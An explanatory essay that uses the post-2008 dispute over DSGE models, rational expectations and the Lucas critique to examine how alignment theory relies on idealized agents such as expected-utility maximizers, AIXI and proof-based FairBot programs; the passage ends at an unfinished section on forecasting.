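# What macroeconomics' debate after the 2008 crisis can teach alignment theory about idealized models

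## What idealized models do macroeconomics and alignment theory use?

Macroeconomics studies output, inflation and employment across whole economies, and what governments and central banks can do about them. Alignment theory, a younger and smaller field, studies whether capable AI systems will pursue what their designers intend. The systems that most worry its researchers do not exist yet, so much of the work consists of reasoning about imaginary agents.

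Macroeconomics and alignment theory both depend on idealizations, which are deliberate false simplifications in a model. Examples include an economy with only one household and an agent with unlimited computing power. Nobody believes that either exists, but that alone doesn't make a model bad, because a model that left nothing out would be useless. The important question is external validity, the degree to which a result from a model or an experiment holds in the real setting where someone wants to apply it. After the 2008 financial crisis, economists argued over the external validity of their main models, with decades of data to draw on. Alignment researchers face a similar question about their ideal agents but have much less evidence.

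### An economy in a few equations

The main model in macroeconomics is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. It represents an economy of optimizing households and firms, hit by random shocks, in which markets balance over time. *Policy Analysis Using DSGE Models* (Sbordone, Tambalotti and colleagues, 2010) explains a small version that tracks only output, inflation and the short-term interest rate, with a block of equations for each. Households spend less when the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) is high, and more when they expect good times. When spending is high, firms must pay people more to work longer hours, so costs and prices rise. Prices rise further if everyone expects inflation. The central bank raises its interest rate when inflation or activity is high and lowers it in a slump, which in turn affects spending.

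Behind the equations stand people solving problems. The model has a representative agent, a single imagined household that stands for all of them; in this case it is the entire population of the United States. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, writes out an even simpler economy in full. Its household chooses consumption c and hours of work n in every period so as to maximize

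E[ U(c₀, n₀) + d·U(c₁, n₁) + d²·U(c₂, n₂) + … ]

where U is the satisfaction from one period, d is a number below one that makes the future count for less, and E is the probability-weighted average over everything that might happen. A representative firm maximizes its expected discounted profits. Wages and interest rates then settle where the household offers exactly as much labour as the firm wants and saves exactly as much as the firm uses in capital. Shocks arrive each period, to productivity for instance, or to the household's patience. Without them the economy would follow a perfectly predictable path, with no booms and no recessions.

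Economists read more into the name "dynamic stochastic general equilibrium" (DSGE) than its words literally mean. *Thoughts on DSGE Macroeconomics* (Korinek 2015) points out that "dynamic" in practice means an infinite horizon, and that economists would not give a two-period model the label. "Stochastic" has usually meant that the model includes shocks, at first to productivity and later of other kinds. "General equilibrium" has come to mean that the modeller derives everything from the choices of individual households and firms.

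Sbordone and colleagues say their version leaves out investment, the difference between people working fewer hours and people losing their jobs, and any obstacle to the smooth working of financial markets. Central banks use bigger models. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's model attributes the behaviour economists observe to underlying shocks they do not observe, according to *DSGE Model Q & A* on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. The bank still uses the model. A June 2026 post on the blog, *The New York Fed DSGE Model Forecast*, offers its projections as an input to the staff's forecasting, not as an official forecast.

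### Rational expectations in a market for one crop

The household in Moll's economy must forecast future wages and interest rates to decide how much to save. Economists usually assume that households have rational expectations, meaning that their forecasts match the model's own forecasts on average. Muth (1961) introduced the idea in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, using a market small enough to solve by hand.

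Farmers grow a crop that nobody can store, and they must decide how much to plant one period before they sell. Prices and quantities are deviations from their normal levels, so that zero means normal. Buyers demand −β × price. Farmers supply γ × expected price, plus a shock, which is the weather. Setting demand equal to supply gives

price = −(γ/β) × expected price − shock/β

so a high expected price leads to heavy planting and then to a low actual price. To find the rational forecast, take the average of both sides as it stands before anyone knows the weather. The average price on the left is the expected price itself, and solving for it gives

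expected price = −expected shock/(β + γ)

If the weather is unpredictable and averages out to zero, farmers simply expect the normal price in every period.

In the older "cobweb" theory, farmers expect the next price to equal the last one. Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and a single bad harvest, a shock of −1, hits a market at its normal level.

| Period | Shock | Price under rational expectations | Price if farmers expect last period's price |
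|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

With rational expectations, the price jumps once and returns to normal. With the backward-looking rule, the high price in period 1 makes farmers overplant, and the glut drives the price down to −0.9. The low price then makes them underplant, and the price keeps swinging, each swing nine-tenths the size of the one before. (Had γ been 1.1, the swings would have grown without limit.) The buyers, land and weather are the same in both columns, so the assumption about expectations determines whether the market swings at all. *Cobweb Theory Market Stability and Price Expectations*, a history of this literature, similarly finds that the conditions under which economists could call a market stable changed fundamentally as they moved from naive to adaptive to rational expectations.

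Muth's main argument for his assumption was that opportunities to profit from better forecasts should not last. If an economist with the right theory could forecast prices much better than the firms in the market, the economist could get rich by speculating, running a firm or selling the forecasts. Muth also cited surveys in which firms' average expectations were considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation, and cycles in hog prices that were too long for the cobweb theory to explain. He was careful about the hog cycles, because shocks that persist from one period to the next make the theories harder to tell apart. He also claimed less than his critics often suppose. He allowed that firms might disagree and make mistakes, and he did not suggest that their scratch work looked anything like his equations.

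If half of each weather shock carries over into the next period, rational farmers allow for this, and after the same bad harvest the price runs 1, 0.26, 0.13. A statistician could fit an equation to such prices and forecast well for years without knowing how farmers think. But the equation's coefficients depend on how long bad weather lasts. If an irrigation scheme made droughts short-lived, farmers would change how they forecast and plant, and the old equation would fail.

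### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas turned this observation against the whole practice of economic policy advice in 1976. The large statistical models of the day described the economy by equations of the form

next state = F(present state, policy, θ, shock)

where θ is a list of numbers that the modeller estimates from past data. To compare two policies, an adviser fed each into the same equations with the same θ. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that θ summarizes people's decision rules, and that sensible people choose their rules in the light of the policy they expect. Change the policy and θ changes too. In his words, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models."

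Lucas worked through cases to show that the error could be large. One was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by implicitly assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a government that wants to fight a recession offers the credit for a short time so that firms will bring their purchases forward. Lucas let the credit switch on and off at random, with probabilities that firms know. At the extreme, where credits come often and never last, switching one on raises the desired stock of capital about seven times as much as in the permanent case. With a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, the factor is about 4.5. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas expected a more realistic treatment of delays to shrink them somewhat, but an estimate that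 is off by several times is still of little use to a finance ministry.

Lucas also criticized the use of the Phillips curve, the statistical relation between inflation and unemployment, which many economists took to mean that a government could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's model, a seller sees the price of his product rise and cannot tell whether demand for it has gone up or all prices are rising. He guesses that the rise is partly due to higher demand, so he produces more. Only unexpected inflation therefore raises output. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output 0.5% above trend. If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, output is 1% above trend, and the data show a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. If the government then keeps inflation at 4%, people come to expect it and output returns to trend.

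Lucas praised the old models' forecasting record. He explained that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting the constants whenever recent errors ran in one direction, so the models followed the drift in θ without anyone knowing its cause. This works for forecasting the next few quarters but doesn't show what a new policy would do.

Most macroeconomists' remedy was to build models from things that should not change when policy does, chiefly people's preferences and firms' technology, and to derive behaviour from them by assuming optimization and rational expectations. This approach led to the DSGE model. Assuming rational expectations was also practical, because the model supplies the expectations itself and economists need no data on what people actually expect. Moll quotes Lucas's ambition, from 1980, to write a FORTRAN program that would take policy rules as input and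 return statistics on how the economy would behave under them.

Keynesian economists tested this diagnosis by checking whether people's behaviour had really shifted with policy in the 1970s, and they mostly looked for other causes of that decade's inflation and unemployment. Korinek accepts the critique but reads it more broadly, to mean that if a modeller leaves something out and that thing changes, the model will be wrong. Optimizing agents are then neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to meet the critique. Many central banks simply added inflation expectations to their older models. DSGE modellers often assume that households are about ten times as willing to vary their working hours as studies of individuals find, because otherwise the model would not match how employment moves in recessions. Such a household no longer describes anyone's real preferences, so there is little reason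 to trust its response to a new policy. Korinek's point seems right, and it applies to any model of an agent that adapts to what others do to it.

### The ideal agents of alignment theory

The best-known idealization in alignment theory came from economics. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that gives every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. For an action a,

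EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a. Take a delivery robot whose utilities are 10 for a parcel on time, 4 for a late one and 0 for a lost one. The main road gives a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of arriving late, which comes to 8.2. A shortcut gives 90% on time and 10% lost, which comes to 9. The robot takes the shortcut. Set the utility of a lost parcel at −10 and the shortcut falls to 8, so it takes the road.

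The household in a DSGE model is this kind of agent, with its utility added up over time. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes two computer scientists, David Parkes and Michael Wellman, who described the aim of AI research as a "synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational person of the textbooks. Naudé also treats the reward and loss functions of machine learning as related to the utility function. But a loss function scores a system during training, and its formula doesn't establish whether the trained system then pursues anything like a utility of its own. Some argue that any sufficiently capable agent must come to behave like a maximizer, but that claim has to be judged separately from the definition.

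An unbounded optimizer is a further idealization, an imagined agent that finds the best action with no limit on computation. With ten possible actions at each of thirty steps, there are 10³⁰ plans, more than any computer could check one by one, but the unbounded optimizer finds the best one at once. Theorists like it because they can study what a perfect search would find without asking how good the agent's search is. The standard example is AIXI, a formal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. Real systems have limited computation. One way to model this limit, which Naudé describes, is to start the agent from a default distribution over its choices and cap how far its deliberation can move it from there.

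Economists' agents also have to know and compute a great deal, though they look modest beside this one. A household with rational expectations must know how wages and interest rates follow from the state of the whole economy. Moll considers this a substantial and arguably unrealistic demand even in models with a single representative household. When households differ in income and wealth, prices depend on how wealth is distributed among them. Each household then has to forecast the entire distribution, and economists struggle to solve the household's decision problem even with their best computers.

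### "As if"

Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of such assumptions in 1953. An expert billiard player's shots can be predicted by assuming that he knows the equations of motion and solves them in his head. This assumption is false, but the predictions work because a player who could not get nearly the same results by practice would not be an expert. Likewise, firms behave as if they calculated the most profitable course, because those that stray too far from it go out of business. Friedman concluded that a theory should be judged only by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose in hand, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

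Friedman's "as if" defence covers fewer cases than its reputation suggests. His main example was the law of falling bodies, which is exact only in a vacuum. In air, it still works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather. He insisted that a theory include a list of the circumstances in which its formula works, which amounts to stating its external validity. He thought experience was more likely to revise this list than any other part of the theory. In both his human examples, something pushes behaviour toward the ideal without anyone doing the calculation. Practice does this for the billiard player, as the threat of bankruptcy does for the firm. Without such a mechanism, we can only hope that people act as if they had done the calculation. Moll's complaint about rational expectations comes down to this, since it is hard to see what would lead ordinary households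 to act as if they had solved a problem that specialists cannot solve.

Alignment theory has the further difficulty that many of its predictions concern systems nobody has built. Friedman wrote that when a theory can't be tested directly, we have to judge it by indirect evidence, including how well the same assumptions have worked for related phenomena. Under that rule, the behaviour of present AI systems is relevant to models of future ones, to a degree that depends on how closely related the systems are.

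### Four jobs for a model

Friedman's phrase "for the purpose in hand" matters because models serve different purposes. The economists Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide list forecasting, story telling and policy experiments as the uses of a DSGE model. A slightly different list is more useful for a comparison with alignment theory: a model can forecast, predict the effect of a policy, serve as a benchmark, or show that something is possible.

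Forecasting depends least on a model's assumptions, because it only requires past patterns to continue for a while, for almost any reason. Predicting the effect of a policy requires more, since the model must stay accurate after someone intervenes and people respond. Sbordone and colleagues use their model to predict policy effects when they conclude that steering expectations can stabilize inflation more effectively than actual changes in the interest rate. Lucas argued that a model's success at forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of policy. His argument also applies outside economics. An engineer might predict quite accurately how an AI system will behave next week under its present training and still have no idea how a new training method would change it.

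A benchmark describes an ideal case so that people can measure departures from it, so its assumptions can be deliberately false. Muth recommended assuming rationality partly because later work could modify the assumption by adding biases or poor information one at a time. Similarly, an unbounded optimizer shows the best that any agent could do in a given environment. The danger is that readers start to treat the benchmark as a description of reality. In the simplest DSGE models, where productivity shocks drive every recession, economic fluctuations are efficient and the government has no reason to act. This result is harmless as a reference point, but a government that took it as advice in a slump could do real damage.

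One example is enough to show that something is possible. The cobweb market proves that prices can keep swinging after a single shock, though it doesn't show how often real markets do so. Alignment theory has many results of this type. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes one about two programs that can read each other's code and must each choose whether to cooperate, in a game where each does better by defecting whatever the other does. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots provably cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If the proof system yields only true statements about the programs, no opponent can exploit them.

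The original FairBot searches through proofs of unlimited length, which no real program can do. The mathematician Andrew Critch replaced it with a version that stops at proofs of length k, and two copies of that program cooperate once k is large enough. This result shows that cooperation is possible but not how large k must be for a specific proof system, which Levine lists as an open problem.

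## What did economists dispute after the 2008 crisis?

Macroeconomists went into the crisis pleased with their models. In *How Did Economists Get It So Wrong?*, Krugman (2009) recalled that Robert Lucas had declared in 2003 that the problem of preventing depressions was solved, and that Olivier Blanchard, then at MIT, had written in 2008 that "the state of macro is good." Blanchard's paper came out in August, the month before the crisis broke.

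American house prices rose roughly two and a half times between 1991 and 2006 and then began to fall. *On DSGE Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, 2018) gives a widely shared account of what happened next. Shadow banks, which do a bank's business without deposit insurance or a promise of help from the Federal Reserve, had taken out short-term loans to buy long-lived assets, many of them tied to mortgages. They had to find new lenders whenever a loan fell due. When lenders refused, the shadow banks sold their assets at fire-sale prices, and a deep recession followed.

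Critics made five complaints about the models: they failed to predict the crisis, their assumptions ruled crises out, they gave policymakers nothing to act on, their precision made people overconfident, and the profession protected them from challenge. Readers can check parts of these complaints against the record, but other parts depend on what a model is for.

### The missed forecast

Krugman's article was the best-known attack on the profession, but he called economists' failure to forecast the crisis "the least of the field's problems" and minded more that they had not thought such a collapse possible. Ten days later, John Cochrane of the University of Chicago angrily answered the complaint about forecasting anyway. Cochrane (2009), in *How did Paul Krugman get it so Wrong?*, relied on the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that asset prices already reflect all public information.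 If investors could tell that shares would crash next month, they would sell today and the crash would come today. The hypothesis therefore implies that nobody can reliably foresee such turns, so a failure to foresee one is not evidence against it. Large price swings are not evidence against it either, since efficient prices need not be stable.

This is a good answer about the date of a crash, but it doesn't address the condition of the financial system. An engineer who can't say when a bridge will fall can still report that it is cracked. Caballero (2010), in *Macroeconomics after the Crisis*, makes about the same distinction, though he is one of the models' harshest critics. He thinks it is almost a tautology that severe crises are unpredictable, because a crisis that people saw coming would not cause such distress. He adds that people who claim to have foreseen one never mention how often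 they predicted things that didn't happen. But he accepts that heavy borrowing and funding long-term assets with short-term debt both make a financial system fragile, and that governments may have reason to act on either.

Christiano and colleagues concede the narrower charge that the models did not show that the economy was growing more vulnerable. They add, correctly, that the overwhelming majority of academics, regulators and practitioners missed it too. A few people did see the danger. Krugman recalls that the Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan warned a 2005 conference in honour of the Fed chairman Alan Greenspan that the financial system was taking on dangerous risks, and that almost everyone present mocked him.

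It is hard to know what to do with a case like Rajan's. Cochrane discusses the similar case of the economist Robert Shiller, who had said for years that house prices might fall. Cochrane argues that heeding Shiller because he was right last time is no better than the earlier advice to heed Greenspan because he had been right several times. A useful warning system needs a procedure that doesn't raise false alarms year after year. The economist Noah Smith points out on his blog Noahpinion that no rival model forecast the crisis either, and Christiano and colleagues doubt that the next generation of models will forecast the next one. Hardly anyone in the debate expects a macroeconomic model to predict when a crisis will happen. The criticism about missed fragility is still valid, but it applies to the whole profession more than to DSGE models in particular.

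### Crises left out by design

*The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of the Economics Profession* (Colander, Goldberg and colleagues, 2009) makes a more serious accusation, that system-wide crises hardly appear in the academic literature on macroeconomics and finance. The standard models describe a stable economy that outside shocks disturb temporarily, although booms and busts have recurred for centuries and economists such as Walter Bagehot and Hyman Minsky had studied them closely. The paper cites some odd results of this neglect. According to one analysis from 2005 and 2006, collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks slice up and resell, might raise the risk of a general crash, but banks needn't worry because insuring against a crash was the government's job. Other researchers argued that people were too cautious with their money because they still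 remembered the Great Depression.

Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, explains why the standard model could not represent a debt crisis. If one representative household stands for everybody, it can only owe money to itself, so all debts cancel out. Nobody can go bankrupt, and nobody can know more about a loan than the person on the other side of it. Some versions do separate firms from households, but Stiglitz (2017), in *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong*, replies that the trouble in 2008 came from what some households had borrowed from others. In his view, the model not only failed to predict the crisis but implied that a crisis of that kind could not occur. Some defenders say that nobody built these models for once-in-a-century crises. Stiglitz compares these defenders to a doctor who tells a seriously ill patient that he only treats colds.

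Blanchard, by 2014 the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave a more sympathetic account of how this happened in the World Economic Forum's *How the crisis changed macroeconomics*. Models with rational expectations are hard to solve because what people do today depends on the future they expect, and that future depends partly on what they do today. The methods economists developed in the 1970s worked only if the economy was roughly linear, meaning that a shock twice as big had twice the effect.

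A lender with assets of 105 and debts of 100 shows what a linear model can miss. If its assets fall by 2 or 4, it can still pay everyone it owes. If they fall by 6, it is bankrupt and its creditors start losing money too. Someone who drew a straight line through only the two smaller losses would not expect the third to hurt creditors.

A straight-line approximation works well as long as shocks stay small. From the early 1980s they did stay small in most rich countries, during a period economists call the Great Moderation. Blanchard says he and his colleagues came to believe that the world was as regular as their methods required. They knew about "dark corners" where an economy can malfunction badly, but thought the economy was far from them. Their courses covered bank runs, often as a problem that deposit insurance had largely solved, and they attributed Japan's long slump to bad policy.

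Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a similar effect of limited computing power in the bank's *Modern Macroeconomic Models as Tools for Economic Policy* (2010). In the 1980s, most researchers could solve a model only if its outcome was the best one possible for society. Every government intervention does harm in such a model, so the economists who used these models concluded that governments should not fight recessions. Their policy advice thus came from a limit on what they could calculate, a connection Kocherlakota calls almost a coincidence. Korinek, who is far more critical of the method, also finds that the assumptions that make a model easy to compute are often the ones that make its economy efficient. They are probably right, since Kocherlakota defends the method and still agrees with a critic on a point so unflattering to it.

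Defenders disputed the claim that the models left finance out. Cochrane wrote that macroeconomists had spent thirty years adding "flaws, frictions and new behaviors" to their models. Christiano and colleagues list DSGE models from well before the crisis that had financial frictions, which make borrowing more expensive or harder when borrowers or banks are weak. In several of them, the credit spread, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay over safe ones, rises and falls for reasons inside the model. Stiglitz had written that standard models ignore this spread, which is wrong if he meant all DSGE models.

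Yet few people used the models with financial frictions. According to Christiano and colleagues, this was partly because postwar recessions in the United States and western Europe did not seem to come from finance until 2008. The stock market crash of 1987 and the end of the technology bubble in 2001 had done little damage to the wider economy. Adding frictions also seemed to make little difference to the models' results. In the most influential model with frictions, which Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist published in 1999, the friction only modestly changes how the economy responds to shocks. A later comparison found that neither of two leading kinds of friction made the standard model fit the data much better.

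This was a reasonable way to choose a model, but postwar American data contained no financial collapse before 2008, so a friction that matters mainly in a collapse was bound to look unimportant. Korinek makes a similar objection to the usual test, in which modellers check whether fluctuations in their simulated economy have, on average, about the same size and timing as real ones. Crises are too rare to affect these averages much, and a good model of crises might even fail the test, because different shocks drive ordinary recessions. Modellers could have learned from the Depression and Japan, as Smith says, but most were trying to match data that included neither.

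Smith seems to give the fairest answer to this charge: there were plenty of models, but anyone who gives advice has to choose among them, and before the crisis leading macroeconomists mostly chose models without finance. The remaining disagreement is about what models are for. Stiglitz accepts that every model simplifies, but objects to what the prevailing models simplified. He would judge a model by how well it explains deep downturns because, he argues, it hardly matters to society whether the economy grows by 3.1% or 3.2% next year. A central banker who has to set interest rates in an ordinary year might well prefer the models Stiglitz criticizes.

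### No playbook

Kocherlakota also wrote that central bankers badly needed a playbook in September 2008, and that macroeconomists, himself included, "failed the country" by not having one. He named three weaknesses in the models. First, researchers had added frictions one at a time, so a model with sticky prices usually had no financial frictions, and models with either friction lacked a realistic labour market. Second, the treatment of banks was crude. The third weakness, which troubled him most, was that the shocks were "patently unrealistic." To produce a recession, a modeller might assume that everyone suddenly wanted to work less, or that technology had got worse across the whole economy. Kocherlakota asked what could have made technology decline in the 1930s.

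He did not think the models had misled policymakers, because policymakers had barely used them. According to the Minneapolis Fed essay, central banks relied on models in the style of the 1960s and 1970s until a few years before the crisis, and the case for the American stimulus plan of January 2009 rested mostly on the same older ideas. Cochrane went further and wrote that if bad ideas had caused bad policy, they must have been the simple Keynesian ones that Washington used. If both men are right, the new models did little harm before the crisis, but only because they had little influence.

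Kocherlakota defended the newer models with an example. American output per person fell by about 4% in the year to June 2009. If everyone can insure fully against losing a job, as in the models of the 1980s, each person loses about two weeks' pay, which is unpleasant but not disastrous. In a model where such insurance is incomplete, most people lose little while some lose half their income or more, and everyone faces the risk of being one of them. Unlike the first model, the second makes longer unemployment benefits essential and suggests judging a recovery more by unemployment than by output.

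Caballero thinks economists had some of the ideas needed to respond to the crisis, though not in their main models. He divides macroeconomics into a core, which builds DSGE models of the whole economy, and a periphery, which builds small models of single mechanisms such as bubbles, fire sales or runs. He thinks governments contained the crisis with ideas from the periphery. In one example, from his work with Arvind Krishnamurthy, each bank in a panic fears that it will do worse than average, which cannot be true of all of them. Suppose one bank in ten will fail, and each of the ten prepares as though it will be the one. Together they hoard enough cash for ten failures, and lending stops. A government that promises to cover whichever bank fails has to pay for only one, and it doesn't need to know more than the banks do.

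Economists could not agree even on the basic mechanism by which government spending affects the economy. Krugman explained recessions as a result of too little demand, using the example of a baby-sitting co-operative of about 150 couples who paid each other in coupons. Most couples wanted to save up more coupons than they had, so few went out, which left few chances to earn coupons. Cochrane started from Ricardian equivalence, a theorem of Robert Barro's. If the government borrows $1,000 per household at 3% and repays it next year with a tax of $1,030, a household that expects the tax saves $1,000 now to pay it. The borrowing therefore stimulates the economy no more than a $1,000 tax today would.

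Cochrane acknowledged that the theorem's assumptions are "obviously not true." He valued it as a benchmark, because anyone who wants to predict the effect of a stimulus then has to specify which assumption fails and by how much. That is a good use of the theorem, but a finance minister who asks what a stimulus will do needs an estimate, which requires measuring how far real households depart from the benchmark.

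### Precision and false confidence

Caballero mainly objected to how economists used their models. He borrowed the phrase "pretense of knowledge" from Friedrich Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture, in which Hayek warned economists against claiming the precision of physics. He thought the core of macroeconomics had begun to confuse "the precision it has achieved about its own world" with precision about the real one.

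One of Caballero's examples is a number that measures how willing a household is to put off spending when interest rates rise. Economists estimate it from data on individuals, then use it to determine how much capital the whole economy supplies. Caballero asks what it has to do with the Chinese bureaucrats and Gulf autocrats who also supply capital. The usual answer is that the economy behaves "as if" one household made all these decisions. He replies that the number is then just a convenient summary, like those in the older models, and shouldn't be called a foundation in individual behaviour. He also complains that economists label the models' well-known failures "puzzles" and set them aside, so no failure ever counts against the theory.

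He thinks adding realism doesn't fix this problem and may make it worse. Each new friction gives the model's households a harder problem to solve, so the assumption that they solve it perfectly becomes less believable. Christiano and colleagues concede something similar about the newer models of financial crises, which assume that people know what can happen in a crisis and how likely it is. They find this implausible for an event that happens two or three times a century.

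Colander and colleagues make a related criticism of the models banks used to measure risk and price assets. They describe a "control illusion", in which exact figures hide a model's weak assumptions from people who did not build it. Many of these models assumed that changes in asset prices follow a bell curve, an assumption that statistical tests reject with 99.999% confidence. The new bundles of loans often had hardly any history, so analysts simulated it using fairly arbitrary guesses about how likely borrowers were to default together.

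Their best example is the crash of October 1987. Many investors had automated a strategy that protects a portfolio by selling shares as prices fall. It works for one investor, whose sales are too small to move the market. But when a small fall made many investors sell at once, their sales pushed prices down further and set off more selling, and American share indices fell by about 20% in a day. The model behind the strategy was accurate only while few people used it. This resembles the Lucas critique, except that the model's users changed the behaviour it described without any change in government policy.

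These models came from finance, however, and whether DSGE models made anybody overconfident is a separate question. Smith agrees that most academic macroeconomists take their models far too seriously, but doubts that this affected the Federal Reserve, because its officials were less confident and had many other advisers. He suspects that two calm decades had made them complacent, but admits that he has no evidence either way. Krugman offers a little evidence, though it also concerns finance. He attributes Greenspan's refusal to rein in risky mortgage lending largely to a belief that modern financial economics had everything under control, and in October 2008 Greenspan said that "the whole intellectual edifice" had collapsed. The claim that DSGE models gave policymakers false confidence is the least well supported of the critics' factual claims.

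Almost nobody on either side proposed abandoning formal models. Krugman blamed economists for mistaking mathematical beauty for truth, but Cochrane thought the field needed more mathematics, because frictions are hard to work out in words. Caballero admitted that people who discuss policy informally often pretend to know even more than modellers do. He wanted to keep the simplest DSGE model as a benchmark but stop building everything else on top of it.

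### Did the profession protect its method?

Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on growth, criticised the behaviour of economists themselves. In the abstract of his 2016 paper *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reprints, he asserted that the field had gone backwards for more than three decades. His technical complaint was about identification, which means working out from data what causes what. If interest rates and output fall together, the central bank may have cut rates because of the slump, or something else may have lowered both. An economist can't tell which from the two series alone, and has to add an assumption from outside the data. Romer thought that the assumptions of modern models were no more credible than those of the early 1970s and were harder to find. In a passage that Angry Bear's *Paul Romer on "The Trouble With Macroecomics"*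 quotes, he argues that the mathematics lets economists move their unproven assumptions further away from the discussion of identification.

Christiano and colleagues concede that economists can't use data on whole economies to tell many DSGE models apart, even when the models give different answers about policy. They propose using evidence about individual people and firms. For example, if a model fits the economy only when firms change their prices every two years on average, but price records show much more frequent changes, the modeller should treat that version as very unlikely. This helps where such records exist and modellers respect them, but they don't always, as the exaggerated labour supply that Korinek criticizes shows.

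Romer also had a social explanation. Bruegel's *The history of the macroeconomic divide* summarizes his view that Lucas and his supporters stopped engaging with outsiders within a few years of their famous critique, and that loyalty then kept them from criticizing one another. Club Troppo's *The Norms of Science* (2018) reproduces an extract in which Romer reports that some economists agreed with him in private but would not say so in public, and that some even discouraged him from speaking out.

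In *Thoughts on "The Trouble with Macroeconomics"*, Kocherlakota (2016) largely agreed that central assumptions, such as rational expectations and the way markets set wages, came from theorists' introspection decades earlier and had little evidence behind them. But he did not think the influence of Lucas and the other leaders explained this. Several lines of research had flourished without their support or against their opposition, and the leaders had gone in directions that the field did not follow. He blamed a taste for all-purpose "machines." In his view, economists admire models that can give precise answers to many questions, and the people who can build them, more than the slow work of finding out how people actually form expectations.

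Korinek's explanation also doesn't assume that anyone behaved badly. A method becomes more useful to each researcher as more colleagues use it, because they can read and extend one another's work, so one method tends to take over. This is harmless if the method can handle everything that matters, but otherwise the whole field has the same blind spots, as it did in 2008. Students spend so long learning to solve the models that they have less time for economics, and the field attracts people who are good at solving them. Korinek, who builds DSGE models himself, wants macroeconomists to tolerate a greater variety of methods and deliberately doesn't name a successor.

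In *Cordon of Conformity*, Servaas Storm (2021) of Delft University of Technology lists ten flaws in DSGE models, each of them fatal in his opinion, and says the models belong in a museum. His criticism of rational expectations is effective. Households in these models know the true model of the economy, but economists themselves don't agree on what it is. In early 2021, for example, even prominent Keynesian economists disagreed with each other about whether President Biden's relief package was far too large.

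Some of his other evidence is weaker. He criticizes three central-bank models because, in them, raising taxes beyond a certain rate brings in no more revenue. He also cites a survey in which no economist on the panel agreed that a tax cut would raise revenue. The survey is compatible with the models, because revenue can peak at a tax rate well above the current one, in which case a cut today would reduce revenue.

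Storm and the models' defenders also disagree about whether central banks really use DSGE models. Christiano and colleagues report that Federal Reserve staff use them, among other models, to prepare scenarios and policy options before each meeting on interest rates, and that many other central banks have them too. They call this passing the market test. Storm calls it make-believe, arguing that the staff rely on an updated traditional model for actual policy and that private banks and companies don't use DSGE models at all. Korinek wrote in 2015 that no major central bank had one as its main model. These reports are compatible if central banks consult DSGE models without depending on them, which would be a modest success. It would also be a weak market test, because by the mid-1990s almost everyone who earned a doctorate in macroeconomics in the United States had trained on such models, so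 central banks were hiring people who already knew how to build them.

### The case for keeping the models

Christiano and colleagues base their defence on policy experiments. Suppose that a central bank wants to switch from targeting inflation to targeting the level of prices. Under the new rule, it would have to make up for a year of low inflation with a year of high inflation. The ideal test would assign the two rules at random to real economies, but nobody can do that. History offers similar episodes, but never quite the same one. Statistical patterns from the past are subject to the Lucas critique, which is that such patterns may change when policy does. The switch would also have several effects that push in opposite directions, so economists need a model to work out how large each one is.

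Most of the critics would agree that economists need some model. Colander and colleagues complained that economists had to fall back on common sense in 2008 because they had no model of a crisis. It is harder to show that the model should be a DSGE model. Christiano and colleagues argue that anyone who relies on several small models has to combine their answers by judgement, which involves assumptions that nobody else can inspect. In a DSGE model the assumptions are explicit, so critics can find the bad ones. This is a real advantage, though Romer would say that few people can find them in a model so complicated.

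Stiglitz disputes the claim that only a DSGE model has proper foundations in individual behaviour. If households save a fixed share of their income, as Keynes supposed, then a model that assumes this also has such foundations. Neither Keynes's account of households nor the DSGE one is quite true, and Stiglitz thinks it is an open question which describes people better. Korinek suggests that a more detailed account of the parts doesn't necessarily make a model more useful, since sick people go to doctors even though physicists understand the smallest processes in the body far better.

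Defenders of the models also argued that the models were already changing. The simplest ones, in which recessions are efficient, had lost favour long before 2008 because they clashed with evidence about households and could not match the movements in working hours. After the crisis, modellers added runs on shadow banks, and households that differ in wealth and can't borrow freely. Christiano and colleagues see a field that learns from data, but they often answer Stiglitz by saying that some DSGE paper already contains whatever he finds missing. Smith's favourite criticism applies to that answer. He says macroeconomists rarely discard a model, so an adviser can find one to support any conclusion. Storm is harsher about the additions made since 2008. He calls them "back-casting," because a modeller who already knows what happened can always add the friction that would have caused it. Testing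 his charge requires data that the modellers had not seen when they made their changes.

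## How well did the equilibrium models forecast?

An out-of-sample forecast covers a period whose data the forecaster did not use to fit the model. It is the usual check on whether a model has captured something lasting, but it isn't always strict. An economist in 2012 can fit a model to data that end in 2008 and then "forecast" 2009, but she already knows what happened and may have chosen the model with that in mind. Forecasts written down at the time are better evidence.

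### Fifteen calm years

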